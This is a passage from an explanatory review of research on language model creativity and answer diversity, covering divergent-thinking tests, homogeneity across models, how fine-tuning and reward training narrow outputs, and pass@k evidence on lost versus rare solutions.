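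| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Models and people scored similarly on originality, with models slightly ahead on two tests and behind on the third. But on all three tests, the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. This is a milder, real-world version of the fixed list, except that the repetition is across different companies' models rather than across one model's conversations.

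Wenger and Kenett checked several other explanations. Models might look alike because they phrase their answers in the same way, so they repeated the comparison using only one-word uses. The gap narrowed but did not close, with 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. Five Llama models, all from Meta, were about as far apart as models from different companies (0.441 and 0.445, respectively), which is surprising if each company's methods give its models a distinct character.

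Changing the prompt made the models' answers somewhat less alike. When the models were told to give bold, original answers and promised $200 for the highest score, the distance between models on the uses test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure of 0.738. Telling them to give bland, "soulless" answers also raised it, to 0.492. The answers were most similar under the ordinary prompt, which only told the models to be helpful.

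The measurement has two weaknesses. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and the models probably learned from much of the same text, so they are not independent of one another as 102 strangers are. Longer lists can also look more alike when each list is embedded as a whole, because they have more chances to share words. The Divergent Association Task avoids that problem by fixing the number of words, and the gap was smallest on that task, though still large.

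A published version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), appeared in March, but the models in the original experiment date from 2024. More recent evidence suggests that the kind of repetition has changed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) applied 25 measures of content and form to models from 2024 to 2026. Over those two years, the answers from any one model became more alike, but different models did not become more like one another. Current models tend to express similar content in different words and structures. A study that used only embeddings could miss much of this, because *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* found that embeddings of whole answers capture content only partially and form hardly at all.

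So between-sample variety itself needs to be divided into variety across one model's answers and variety across models. Switching between companies' models gives a user more variety if the repetition is mostly within each model, as the newer trend suggests, than if all the models share the same few ideas, as Jiang and colleagues found in *Artificial Hivemind*.

### Random nouns and the Divergent Association Task

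The Divergent Association Task is popular with AI researchers because a computer can score it without human judges. People's scores correlate with their results on the Alternate Uses test and stay stable when they repeat the task. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) concludes that the task is not a valid test of language models.

Each model produced 500 lists at each of up to three temperatures. A list's score is the average distance in meaning between its first seven valid words. For comparison, a simple program drew nouns at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database. No family of models scored higher than the random nouns at any temperature.

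That result depends somewhat on the scoring. The usual version of the test measures distance with an older kind of word embedding, which tends to exaggerate the distance between rare words. Nakajima and colleagues used a newer one that is less sensitive to rarity. The two methods gave mostly similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Earlier researchers using the older scoring also found that random words generally scored best.

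Random nouns would probably outscore most people too, but the test still works for people. It is hard for them because one word brings related words to mind, as "cat" leads to "dog", and a high score means that someone has resisted those associations. A program that draws words from a dictionary has no associations to resist. As Guilford and Hoepfner's own classification implies, a test measures whatever makes it difficult, and what makes this one difficult varies between test-takers.

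A language model falls somewhere between the person and the program. It has strong associations between words, and its lists score lower than random nouns, which suggests that these associations limit them. The score may therefore measure something real in a model, but a higher score could also mean only that the lists have become more random. Anyone who raises it by prompting or by steering the model's weights still has to rule that out.

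Nakajima and colleagues propose a modified test in which the model has to give ten words that are as different from each other as possible but still related to a cue word. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's list included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Random nouns fail this version because they are unrelated to the cue. This requirement reflects the standard definition of creativity in psychology, which requires ideas to be appropriate as well as new, and it addresses part of Cropley's objection.

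The models also ranked differently on the modified test. Smaller model families often did best, while more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and gave less varied words. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* found that larger models score higher on word-association and writing tasks, but that the gains shrink as models grow. Whether larger models are better divergent thinkers therefore depends on whether the test requires relevance and how it scores relevance.

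### Models as creative partners

If test scores mean the same thing in models as in people, a model that scores above the average person should be at least as good a creative partner. Lai and Beaty's preregistered experiment, *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, compared 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs of one person and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The pairs took the Alternate Uses test and wrote short stories, and the partners took turns responding first.

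The apparent advantage of human-AI pairs came mainly from the length of GPT-4o's responses. Their ideas were no more original or diverse than those of human pairs, and working with the model made people's own responses less creative than working with another person did. Pairs of people worked together more effectively, and their advantage grew over time.

The human pairs also brought together 136 different people, while the other 72 participants all had the same partner. A model that gives every pair good but similar ideas, as the fixed-list model from the brick example would, could score well in each session and still add little to the variety of the whole group.

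PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes a similar result from an experiment with 202 university students in Germany. They worked on four creative tasks with another student, ChatGPT or Google searches, and the pairs of students produced the most original ideas. This makes it less likely that Lai and Beaty's result was a fluke, although both experiments used models that are now well behind the best.

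People may also have been using the models badly. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative* (2025) describes research in which people and AI did not automatically become more creative together, even after many rounds, but did improve when people received instructions on how to develop ideas with the AI. The partner experiments therefore test a model together with a way of using it. They are still evidence against treating a high test score as a sign of usefulness, because the score does not measure how well the model builds on someone else's idea.

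### Cheap ideas and published answers

People need time and effort to come up with ideas. In *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance*, Said-Metwaly and Van den Noortgate pooled earlier experiments and found that people give more original answers when they have more time. A fluency score is meaningful under a time limit because everyone has the same few minutes, and most people could not list twenty uses for an object in that time.

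A model asked to list fifty uses for an object will write fifty. At 20 tokens per use and $10 per million tokens, a thousand uses would cost 20 cents. The model's fluency score therefore mostly measures how many answers the prompt requested, and any originality score that rises with the number of answers has the same problem. Researchers can remove the effect by comparing the same number of ideas from each list.

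Models can also generate many ideas easily, which is an advantage as long as the ideas differ. The earlier calculation, in which each answer has a 2 percent chance of being unique, assumes that the answers are independent. With 1,000 independent answers, a model could expect 20 unique ones. If it repeats the same ten answers a hundred times, it has only ten chances at a unique one. The number of answers is therefore a poor measure of a model's ability, but generating more of them can help a search, depending on how much the answers vary between samples.

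Models may also have seen answers to the standard tests. Psychologists have published thousands of people's responses, sometimes with their scores. Wenger and Kenett used such responses to check their own human sample, and warned that models might have trained on them. Guilford would have classed repeating a remembered answer as memory rather than divergent production. People also recall uses they have seen, so the difference is one of degree, but few people have read a large collection of other people's answers before taking the test.

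Nakajima and colleagues found direct evidence that models' training text covers at least one of the tests. They asked models for ten words that would maximise the Divergent Association Task score, without explaining what earns a high score. Most model families scored higher than with the normal instructions, so their training text must have included information about how the test works. This does not prove that the models had memorised good answers, but a psychologist would exclude a person who knew that much about the scoring.

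New questions reduce the problem. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, by Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, introduces KOMBINE, a test built from random pairs of things with no known relationship, such as a blue whale and a mattress. The test-taker must connect the two and, in some tasks, use the connection to invent something. Claude Fable 5 matched the barnacles on a whale's skin with the dust mites in a mattress cover, then proposed a whale-grooming drone based on a vacuum cleaner.

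Schapiro and colleagues tested 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and 75 people. The people scored below nearly every model on each task, often because they could not find a valid connection. The pairs were so odd that the models probably did not get their lead from published answers, though their broad knowledge must have helped.

About one in five inventions still reused at least two properties that another model had invented for the same pair, and this was 2.3 times as likely between models from the same company as between models from different companies. People's answers also covered different areas of meaning from the models' answers, so people who scored lower could still add ideas the models had missed.

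## Which stage of training narrows answers, and whether the lost answers were good

Karouzos and colleagues also measured how varied Olmo 3's answers were after each stage of training. The table shows how much the average embedding distance between answers changed at each stage across their fifteen tasks, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
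| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | not used |
| Preference tuning | −4 | −23 | not used |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 | 93 |

In both assistant lines, variety fell most during supervised fine-tuning, before the model had received any reward. Reinforcement learning changed it little on average, and slightly raised it in the Think line.

The Instruct column does not show that Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model. That model's variety had already fallen to 38 percent of the base model's, and Instruct's fine-tuning brought it back up to 62 percent. The same method therefore lowered variety in one round and raised it in the next. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the examples, which came from only two AI models in the first round and from a wider set of sources in the second. That is plausible, but the experiment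 cannot confirm it, because retraining a narrow model on almost any new data might restore some variety.

The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence that rewards don't narrow answers than it looks, because most of these models had not improved much, and a model that training has barely changed will keep most of its variety. On the GSM8K math problems, the six models got between 50 and 61 percent right with a single answer, close to the base model's 56 percent and far below Think's 93 percent. The most informative exception is a version that trained for longer on code. Its success rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, rose from below 20 percent to about 66 percent. The overall distance between its answers stayed close to the base model's, but its correct programs were more alike than the base model's correct programs (a distance of 0.071 against 0.123).

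On GSM8K, the reward stage did narrow the Instruct line's answers. Fine-tuning left the model with 61 percent of the base model's variety, preference tuning raised that to 82 percent, and reinforcement learning cut it to 45 percent. Fewer errors cannot explain much of that last drop, since accuracy rose only from 77 to 80 percent and the distance between correct answers fell almost as sharply as the distance between all answers. Dymetman pointed out, and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also proves, that a reward of one or zero does not favour keeping several correct answers over keeping one.

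Karouzos and colleagues also had Think answer without writing out its reasoning, to test whether the reasoning makes its answers more alike. They report that variety did not recover, and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights. Their figures support this for mathematics and code but less clearly for summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the extra variety was probably error.

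These seven-billion-parameter models are far smaller than the leading systems. The Think and Instruct lines differ in their data, starting point and accuracy, so their narrowing at different stages can't be attributed to any one of these differences. The measurements also leave out the written reasoning, so they could miss variety in how a model reaches its answers.

### Imitation copies the variety of its source

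Other stage-by-stage studies also find an early drop. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, in both Tulu 3 and Olmo 3. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared stories written by model versions from another open training recipe. It found the largest drop at fine-tuning and further drops after preference tuning or reinforcement learning, but warns that the pattern depends on the recipe and model size. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety fell at every stage in a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. Its measure needs no embeddings and is based on how unlikely each answer is under a language model, given the earlier answers.

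This does not mean that imitation has to narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with the people they are supposed to imitate, using the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If people split 80 to 20 between two answers, that chance is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. For a model that splits 95 to 5, it is about 0.91, so the model's answers are too uniform. For a model that splits 60 to 40, it is 0.52, so the answers are too varied. Dividing each model's figure by the human one gives ratios of 1.33 and 0.76, where 1 would mean the model's answers are as varied as people's.

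The researchers tested four small chat models, two from the Gemma family and two from Qwen, on questions from three large opinion surveys. Each model had to answer as a member of a demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of the four were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, every model's median ratio was within 10 percent of 1 on every survey. The fourth model started close to the human level but at first became more uniform, reaching a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. Small sets of examples can therefore narrow a model that larger sets would not. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes such narrowing to models overfitting to the dominant patterns in small, curated datasets and neglecting rarer ones.

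On programming problems, both Gemma models wrote less varied solutions than humans did, and both Qwen models wrote more varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level of variety. However, the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from programs that did not work.

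The study also proves a limit on how wrong the variety of a good imitator can be. Let C(p) be the chance that two answers from the target match, and C(q) the same for the model. Then

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

where KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the model. If that divergence is 0.01, the two chances can differ by at most 0.1. But the target is whatever produced the examples. A model that perfectly imitates two AI systems will be as varied as those two systems together, however varied people are. This fits Olmo 3, where the narrowest examples came before the steepest loss.

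### Stories from four versions of one model

Fiction is a useful test because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model the openings of human stories and had each version continue each one five times. Most of the openings came from 3,023 stories published in *The New Yorker*, and the table shows the results for those.

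The first measure is how unevenly the topic shifts from one sentence to the next, calculated as the standard deviation of the shifts divided by their average. The second is how much writing style varies across stories, scaled so that human writers score 1. The third is how much style varies among the five continuations of one opening, scaled so that the base model scores 1.

| Writer | Unevenness of topic shifts | Style across stories | Style within one opening |
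|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.105 | 1.00 | no data |
| Base model | 0.096 | 6.03 | 1.00 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.089 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| After preference tuning | 0.081 | 0.49 | about 0.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.52 | about 0.4 |

Which stage narrows fiction most depends on the measure. Across stories, nearly all of the loss of variety came with supervised fine-tuning. Within one opening, which is closer to what mode collapse means, preference tuning removed far more variety than fine-tuning did. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards caused almost no further loss on any measure, perhaps because few stories have an answer to check.

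The base model was also a poor standard for judging what was lost, because its style varied six times as much as the human authors' did. Much of the variation that fine-tuning removed was therefore excess, and only preference tuning took the model far below the human level. Emotion also went from above the human level to below it. Conflict was expressed in 47 percent of the base model's sentences, about 20 percent of the human authors', and 7.5 percent of the finished model's. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the finished model's stories felt flatter, so these figures measure differences in the text, not its quality.

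The first step in the table also changes the prompt. The base model received only the story's opening, while the later versions received an instruction to continue it. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) show that a prompt can narrow a model's answers without any training. They gave the Llama 2 base model three example questions with good answers before each of 50 open-ended questions. The vocabulary overlap between its answers rose from 0.11 to 0.24, more than halfway to the finished chat model's 0.34. Longer answers share more words, which accounts for some of the increase. Even so, a good prompt alone would probably cause some of the narrowing attributed to fine-tuning in comparisons that give the base model a bare question.

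Similar stories also share names and settings, which researchers can look for in the training data. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four current models for a story 20,000 times in total. At least one of eleven words appeared in 88 percent of the results. Over half of all the stories had a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias, a name roughly 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels.

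One of the four models was from the Olmo 3 family, so Hamilton and Mimno could search its training data. The eleven words appeared in 3.0 percent of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0 percent of the preferred stories in preference tuning and 10.9 percent of those in reinforcement learning. A model that reproduced its average training story would rarely write about lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which were common in these stories, and towards the safest stories left.

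The percentages do not show which stage is responsible. Fine-tuning used so many more stories that it still supplied about two-thirds of those containing the words. Many of the training stories were fan fiction, which a user normally has to request. The examples closest to a bare "write a story" prompt could mention lighthouses far more often than average, in which case imitation would explain more of the pattern. Sampling stories from the intermediate versions of Olmo 3 would show when Elias became common.

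### Whether rewards come first

Olmo 3 lost more variety to imitation than to all later training combined, in both assistant lines. Variety therefore doesn't always fall mainly when rewards begin, as it would if rewards were what turned models into convergent thinkers. The evidence fits that view better if preference tuning counts as a reward stage, since preference tuning removed 23 percent of the base model's variety in the Instruct line and, in Li and colleagues' study, most of the variety within a story opening. Evidence that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards narrows answers is limited to particular tasks, such as GSM8K.

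The prediction also implies that the size of the loss should depend on what is rewarded, and the results support this part better. The RL-Zero model rewarded for following instructions kept 99 percent of the base model's variety, while the original version trained on code kept 88 percent. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail test of a program narrows the possible answers more than a format check does. This is weak evidence because there are only a few models to compare.

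Rewards could also cause narrowing during imitation. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models that wrote Think's examples, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. If rewards had already narrowed its answers, Olmo 3 would have copied that narrower range without receiving a reward. To test this, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on answers from a reward-trained model and another on answers from many people, using the same questions and number of examples. The survey experiments suggest that the second copy would stay more varied, but they did not include a model trained like the first.

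### Removed errors and lost alternatives

On six tasks with an automatic check, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance between all sixteen answers, then between only the correct ones, to separate narrowing from the removal of errors. On GSM8K, the distance between all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model, a drop of 0.121. Between correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. The second drop is about 70 percent of the first, so by this measure about 70 percent of the loss came from narrowing among correct answers and the rest from the removal of errors.

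The next table gives the share of the loss that comes from narrowing among correct answers. The first column of figures gives the shares Karouzos and colleagues report in their text, and the second gives the result of applying the division to their published averages for the finished models. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, and MBPP is another set of short Python exercises.

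| Task | Stated share (%) | Share from the averages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83 | 91 to 95 |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57 to 64 | 60 to 71 |
| MBPP | 38 | 62 to 65 |
| HumanEval | under 10 | about 10 |

The two columns agree reasonably well except on MBPP. By the averages there, narrowing accounts for 62 percent of the Instruct model's loss and removed errors for 38 percent, so the stated figure may be the share for errors. A comparison of program structure also supports the higher figure for narrowing. Among correct MBPP programs, the structural distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct. On HumanEval it hardly changed, which fits narrowing's small share of the loss there. The base model failed most of the HumanEval exercises, so most of its variety came from programs that did not work.

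These shares are also rough because a problem counts towards the distance between correct answers only if the model solved it at least twice in sixteen tries. The base model's figure therefore depends more on easy problems than Think's does. If easy problems have fewer different solutions, the calculation underestimates how much variety training removed.

The lost variety among correct answers can be useful. With its written reasoning switched off, Think got about 49 percent of a set of algebra problems right, the same as the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as far apart as Think's, and majority voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. A difference in initial accuracy can't explain the larger gain, because the two models started with the same score, but the spread of wrong answers also affects a vote.

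Training left models able to answer fewer questions correctly on TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions. In sixteen tries, the base model gave at least one correct answer to 28.5 percent of the questions, while the finished assistants did so for only 19 to 20 percent. The assistants were also slightly less accurate when given one try, so losing variety did not make them more reliable.

### Several views in one answer

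Lake and colleagues argue that most of the apparent loss is harmless, because a finished model often puts into one answer what a base model spreads over several. They compared the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 yes-or-no questions about controversial topics, drawing five answers to each. The base model's answers averaged 37 words and usually took one side, while the chat model's averaged 412 words and mostly presented both. They describe this as a move towards Overton pluralism, in which a single answer covers the range of reasonable views.

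They also checked whether the chat model had dropped useful information. For the 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base model answer was and how much of it the chat model's answer covered. The base model answers with the most content missing from the chat model's answer tended to be the least helpful. GPT-4 is itself a chat model and may underrate answers that do not sound like its own, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Still, this is a good explanation for advice and factual questions, where a reader loses little if five short answers become one long one.

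Combining several answers into one works less well for stories and programs. A single story can't offer the same choice as five, and a program that contains five algorithms still runs only one at a time. A user who wants alternative stories or programs needs separate answers that differ, or a list.

Both finished Olmo 3 assistants wrote much less varied stories than the base model, but a separate language model preferred their stories to the base model's 97 percent of the time. The judge may be biased toward the kind of story the assistants write. However, West and Potts found that human readers also tended to prefer pleasant poems to original ones, so that bias may not be the whole explanation. A user who wants one good story is probably better off with the assistant, even if the story resembles others it writes.

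### More good answers and more repeats

Programs allow a stricter count of distinct answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify the input but let the model choose what the program does. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if their outputs always matched, so differences in wording did not affect the count as they can affect an embedding distance.

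Models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families produced more varied valid programs after preference tuning or reinforcement learning than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning did. The preference-tuned models scored higher because many more of their programs ran. Among valid programs alone, their output was less varied than that of the models with only supervised fine-tuning. Running without errors is a weak test of quality, and one version of the score also treats a working program and a broken one as different, so that version does not measure only variety among working programs. In creative writing, where a language model judged both quality and similarity, the tuned models again scored higher when the score included quality.

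This supports the prediction that training removes good alternatives as well as errors. The trained model gives less probability to some good answers and repeats others, but the user may still see more good answers than before. Which effect matters more depends on how many answers the user draws.

Suppose a base model writes a working program 20 percent of the time, spread evenly over 200 different programs. After training, it succeeds 90 percent of the time but knows only 20 programs. If p is the success rate and M the number of programs, the average number of different working programs in n draws is

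M × (1 − (1 − p/M)ⁿ)

| Number of draws | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 15 |
| 320 | 55 | 20 |

At 32 draws, the number Shypula and colleagues used, the trained model finds more than twice as many programs as the base model. By 320 draws, the trained model has no new programs left to find, but the base model is still finding them. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. A similar reversal could explain this, although real models do not spread their answers evenly.

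## Whether reward training removes solutions or makes them rarer

If a solution stops appearing after reward training, the model may have lost the ability to produce it, or may still produce it very rarely. The two cases look the same in a handful of samples, but more samples or a better prompt can recover the solution only if the model can still produce it. The claim that trained models lack divergent production depends on which case is more common. A model that can still produce the alternatives strongly favors the usual answer but does not lack divergent production.

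### What repeated failure can show

A pass@k curve, which plots the share of problems solved against the number of draws, can show whether training removed solutions or made them rarer, if it covers enough draws. Suppose a base model can solve 80 percent of the problems in a test, each with a 5 percent chance per draw. Reward training raises that chance to 60 percent for problems that make up 60 percent of the test. For the remaining solvable problems, 20 percent of the test, training either eliminates the solutions or cuts their chance to one in 2,000 per draw. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at least once.

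| Draws per problem | Base model | Trained, solutions lost | Trained, solutions rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 16 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| 128 | 80 | 60 | 61 |
| 1,024 | 80 | 60 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 60 | 80 |

The base model overtakes both trained models somewhere between 16 and 128 draws, which shows that training made performance worse at larger numbers of draws. The two trained models still perform almost identically at 128 draws. They differ clearly only after about a thousand, when one curve has flattened and the other is still rising.

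No finite number of failed draws proves that a solution is gone. If a model fails a problem 256 times, we can be 95 percent confident only that its chance of success per draw is below about 1.2 percent. After 1,024 failures, the bound is about 0.3 percent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even drawing tokens at random would eventually produce correct reasoning, given an astronomically large number of draws. A top-p limit, however, can make a solution impossible to draw even though the model gives it some probability, because the program never picks tokens outside the limit. In practice, a "lost" solution is one that does not appear within a practical number of draws, under particular settings and with a particular prompt.

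### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues measured pass@k at large values of k to test whether reward training teaches models to solve new problems. For mathematics, they compared a Llama 3.1 model and three sizes of Qwen2.5, up to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics with diagrams.

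The trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one try, but after tens or hundreds of tries the base models caught up and usually passed them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. On the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a batch of programming problems, a model solved 23 before reward training and 20 afterwards, including one it had not solved before.

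A model can reach the correct final number by luck, and this becomes more likely as it samples more answers. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems from the base model and for 23 of 25 from the trained one. Their reading may have been lenient. They print two AIME solutions as examples of the base model's correct reasoning, and one reaches the right answer, 73, because two errors cancel. The model gives a sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. Its method is still sound. Luck is a much smaller problem in programming, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests.

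Their controlled comparison supports a weaker conclusion than their main claim. They trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems with each of six reinforcement learning algorithms, then tested the resulting models on 821 other problems.

| Version | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 |
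| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 |
| GRPO, 150 updates | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| GRPO, 450 updates | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Three of the six algorithms matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 draws, and all six beat it on an easier test, MATH-500. The clearest loss came from longer training. Between 150 and 450 updates, GRPO gained 3 points on a single try and lost more than 4 at 256 draws. Reward training can therefore more than double a model's single-try accuracy before its accuracy over many draws falls much.

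Lower randomness explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were about as unpredictable as the base model's. Its scores at large k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. If training had only sharpened the distribution, as a low temperature does, raising the temperature should have reversed most of the loss. Training must also have changed the relative likelihood of different solutions.

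By contrast, a model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored above its base model along the whole curve. Imitation narrowed Olmo 3's answers more than reward training did, but it can also supply solutions that a model would rarely have found on its own.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reward-trained models stay within what their base models could already do. As further evidence, they report that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems. Their models were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

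### Practice on problems already solved

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* explains the same falling curves without assuming that reward training has a fixed ceiling. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k (1 − p)^(k − 1)

At k = 256, this rate is 256 when p is zero and less than a trillionth when p is one in eight, so the score on a problem that the model solves once in eight tries has almost no room to rise. Training typically draws eight or sixteen answers to each practice problem, and it keeps reinforcing the most common solutions to such a problem anyway, which the researchers call overtraining. Problems that the model solves frequently stay solved, so the falling score must come from other problems. The narrowing must therefore spread from easy problems to hard ones.

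The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems. Problems that the model solved at least seven times in eight grew from 16 to 64 percent of its practice. On two hard tests, average pass@256 fell from 79.7 percent for the base model to 75.2 after the fifth epoch and 70.6 after the twentieth. Average pass@1 rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent between the fifth and twentieth epochs, so about half of the loss in pass@256 came after single-try accuracy had almost stopped improving.

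In the key experiment, the model trained only on problems that it had failed in all eight tries. With no correct answers to reinforce, training could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for other answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the hard tests. It tended to fall when the model trained only on problems with more successes, and it fell further at higher success rates.

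One success in eight tries is weak evidence that a problem is easy. A model that solves a problem 0.5 percent of the time will succeed at least once in eight tries about 4 percent of the time, yet its pass@256 on that problem is only 72 percent, which leaves room to improve. The full method therefore reduces a problem's weight gradually as successes increase. It also gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones. The table compares its pass@256 scores with those of REINFORCE, a basic reward method.

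| Test | Base model | REINFORCE | Weighted by past success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

On the first three tests, the trained model solved about as many problems as the base model when given many tries, and its single-try accuracy improved (from 24.4 to 37.1 percent on MinervaMath, for example). The gain on AIME 2025 is three more problems solved, which looks large as a percentage because the test has only 30 problems.

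The paper also argues that a model can gain new abilities even when the total number of problems it can solve falls. If a base model can solve 75 of 100 problems, and training adds five new ones but loses ten, the total falls to 70. The researchers followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some of these became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before.

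Chance accounts for some of this movement. A model that solves a problem 0.2 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the problem could appear newly solvable in the next 256 draws without any training. The researchers analysed this noise, but the experiment on failed problems is stronger evidence because the total itself rose in that experiment.

The dispute with Yue and colleagues is therefore partly about what counts as a new ability. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 20, the model has gained a new ability when judged on 256 draws, but is making better use of an old one when judged on 100,000. Under either standard, how many problems a model loses the ability to solve depends on how long developers train it and which problems they train it on.

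### Solutions that training no longer sees

A solution can remain in a model but be sampled too rarely for training to make it common again, because reinforcement learning rewards only sampled answers. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated this with 300 possible answers, including two groups of correct ones. Even when both groups started out equally likely and earned the same reward, chance differences in how often each was sampled made their probabilities diverge. The same effect could explain why a few of GX-Chen and colleagues' models ended up answering 2 every time, although they had started out answering 1 more often.

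They then ran 900 simulations with various batch sizes, starting proportions and KL penalties. In 92.4 percent of them, one group's expected number of appearances fell below one per batch within 1,000 updates. Only 2.6 percent of those groups climbed back above one in the next 200 updates. The trap does not depend on the details of the simulation, but these rates would not carry over to a real model, where reinforcing one answer also affects similar ones.

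Their remedy is to store varied correct solutions from the base model before training, then retrain on any that have become less likely. In a model with half a billion parameters, average pass@8 across six mathematics tests was 46.9 percent with this method and 45.4 percent with ordinary reward training, with no loss of accuracy on a single try. The base model averaged 44.2 percent, so ordinary training had not reduced average pass@8.

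In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the loss of rare solutions irreversible and attribute it to penalties for wrong answers as well as rewards for right ones. When training lowers the probability of a wrong token, the raw score of every other token rises in proportion to its current probability. Most of the freed probability therefore goes to tokens that were already common.

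This seems to contradict the overtraining experiment, in which learning only from wrong answers widened the range of problems the model could solve. Both results can hold if the effect depends on how common the wrong answers are. When the model usually solves a problem, errors are rare, and penalising them strengthens the usual solution. But if it never solves the problem, its common answers are wrong, so penalising them makes other answers more likely.

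After each error, Wang and colleagues' method moves probability back towards the tokens that are most likely under the base model. They report that this recovers 1.5 to 3.3 percent in pass@k. "Irreversible" therefore applies to ordinary training, since a developer who keeps the base model can use it to restore some of what the trained model no longer samples.

### Methods that a prompt cannot bring back

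The strongest evidence that reward training removes solutions entirely comes from *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, which studies training runs that continue until accuracy suddenly collapses. The paper assigns two answers to the same strategy if making one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if updates based on other answers affect both in much the same way. On MATH-500, answers that used the same recognisable method were much more strongly linked in this sense than answers that used different methods.

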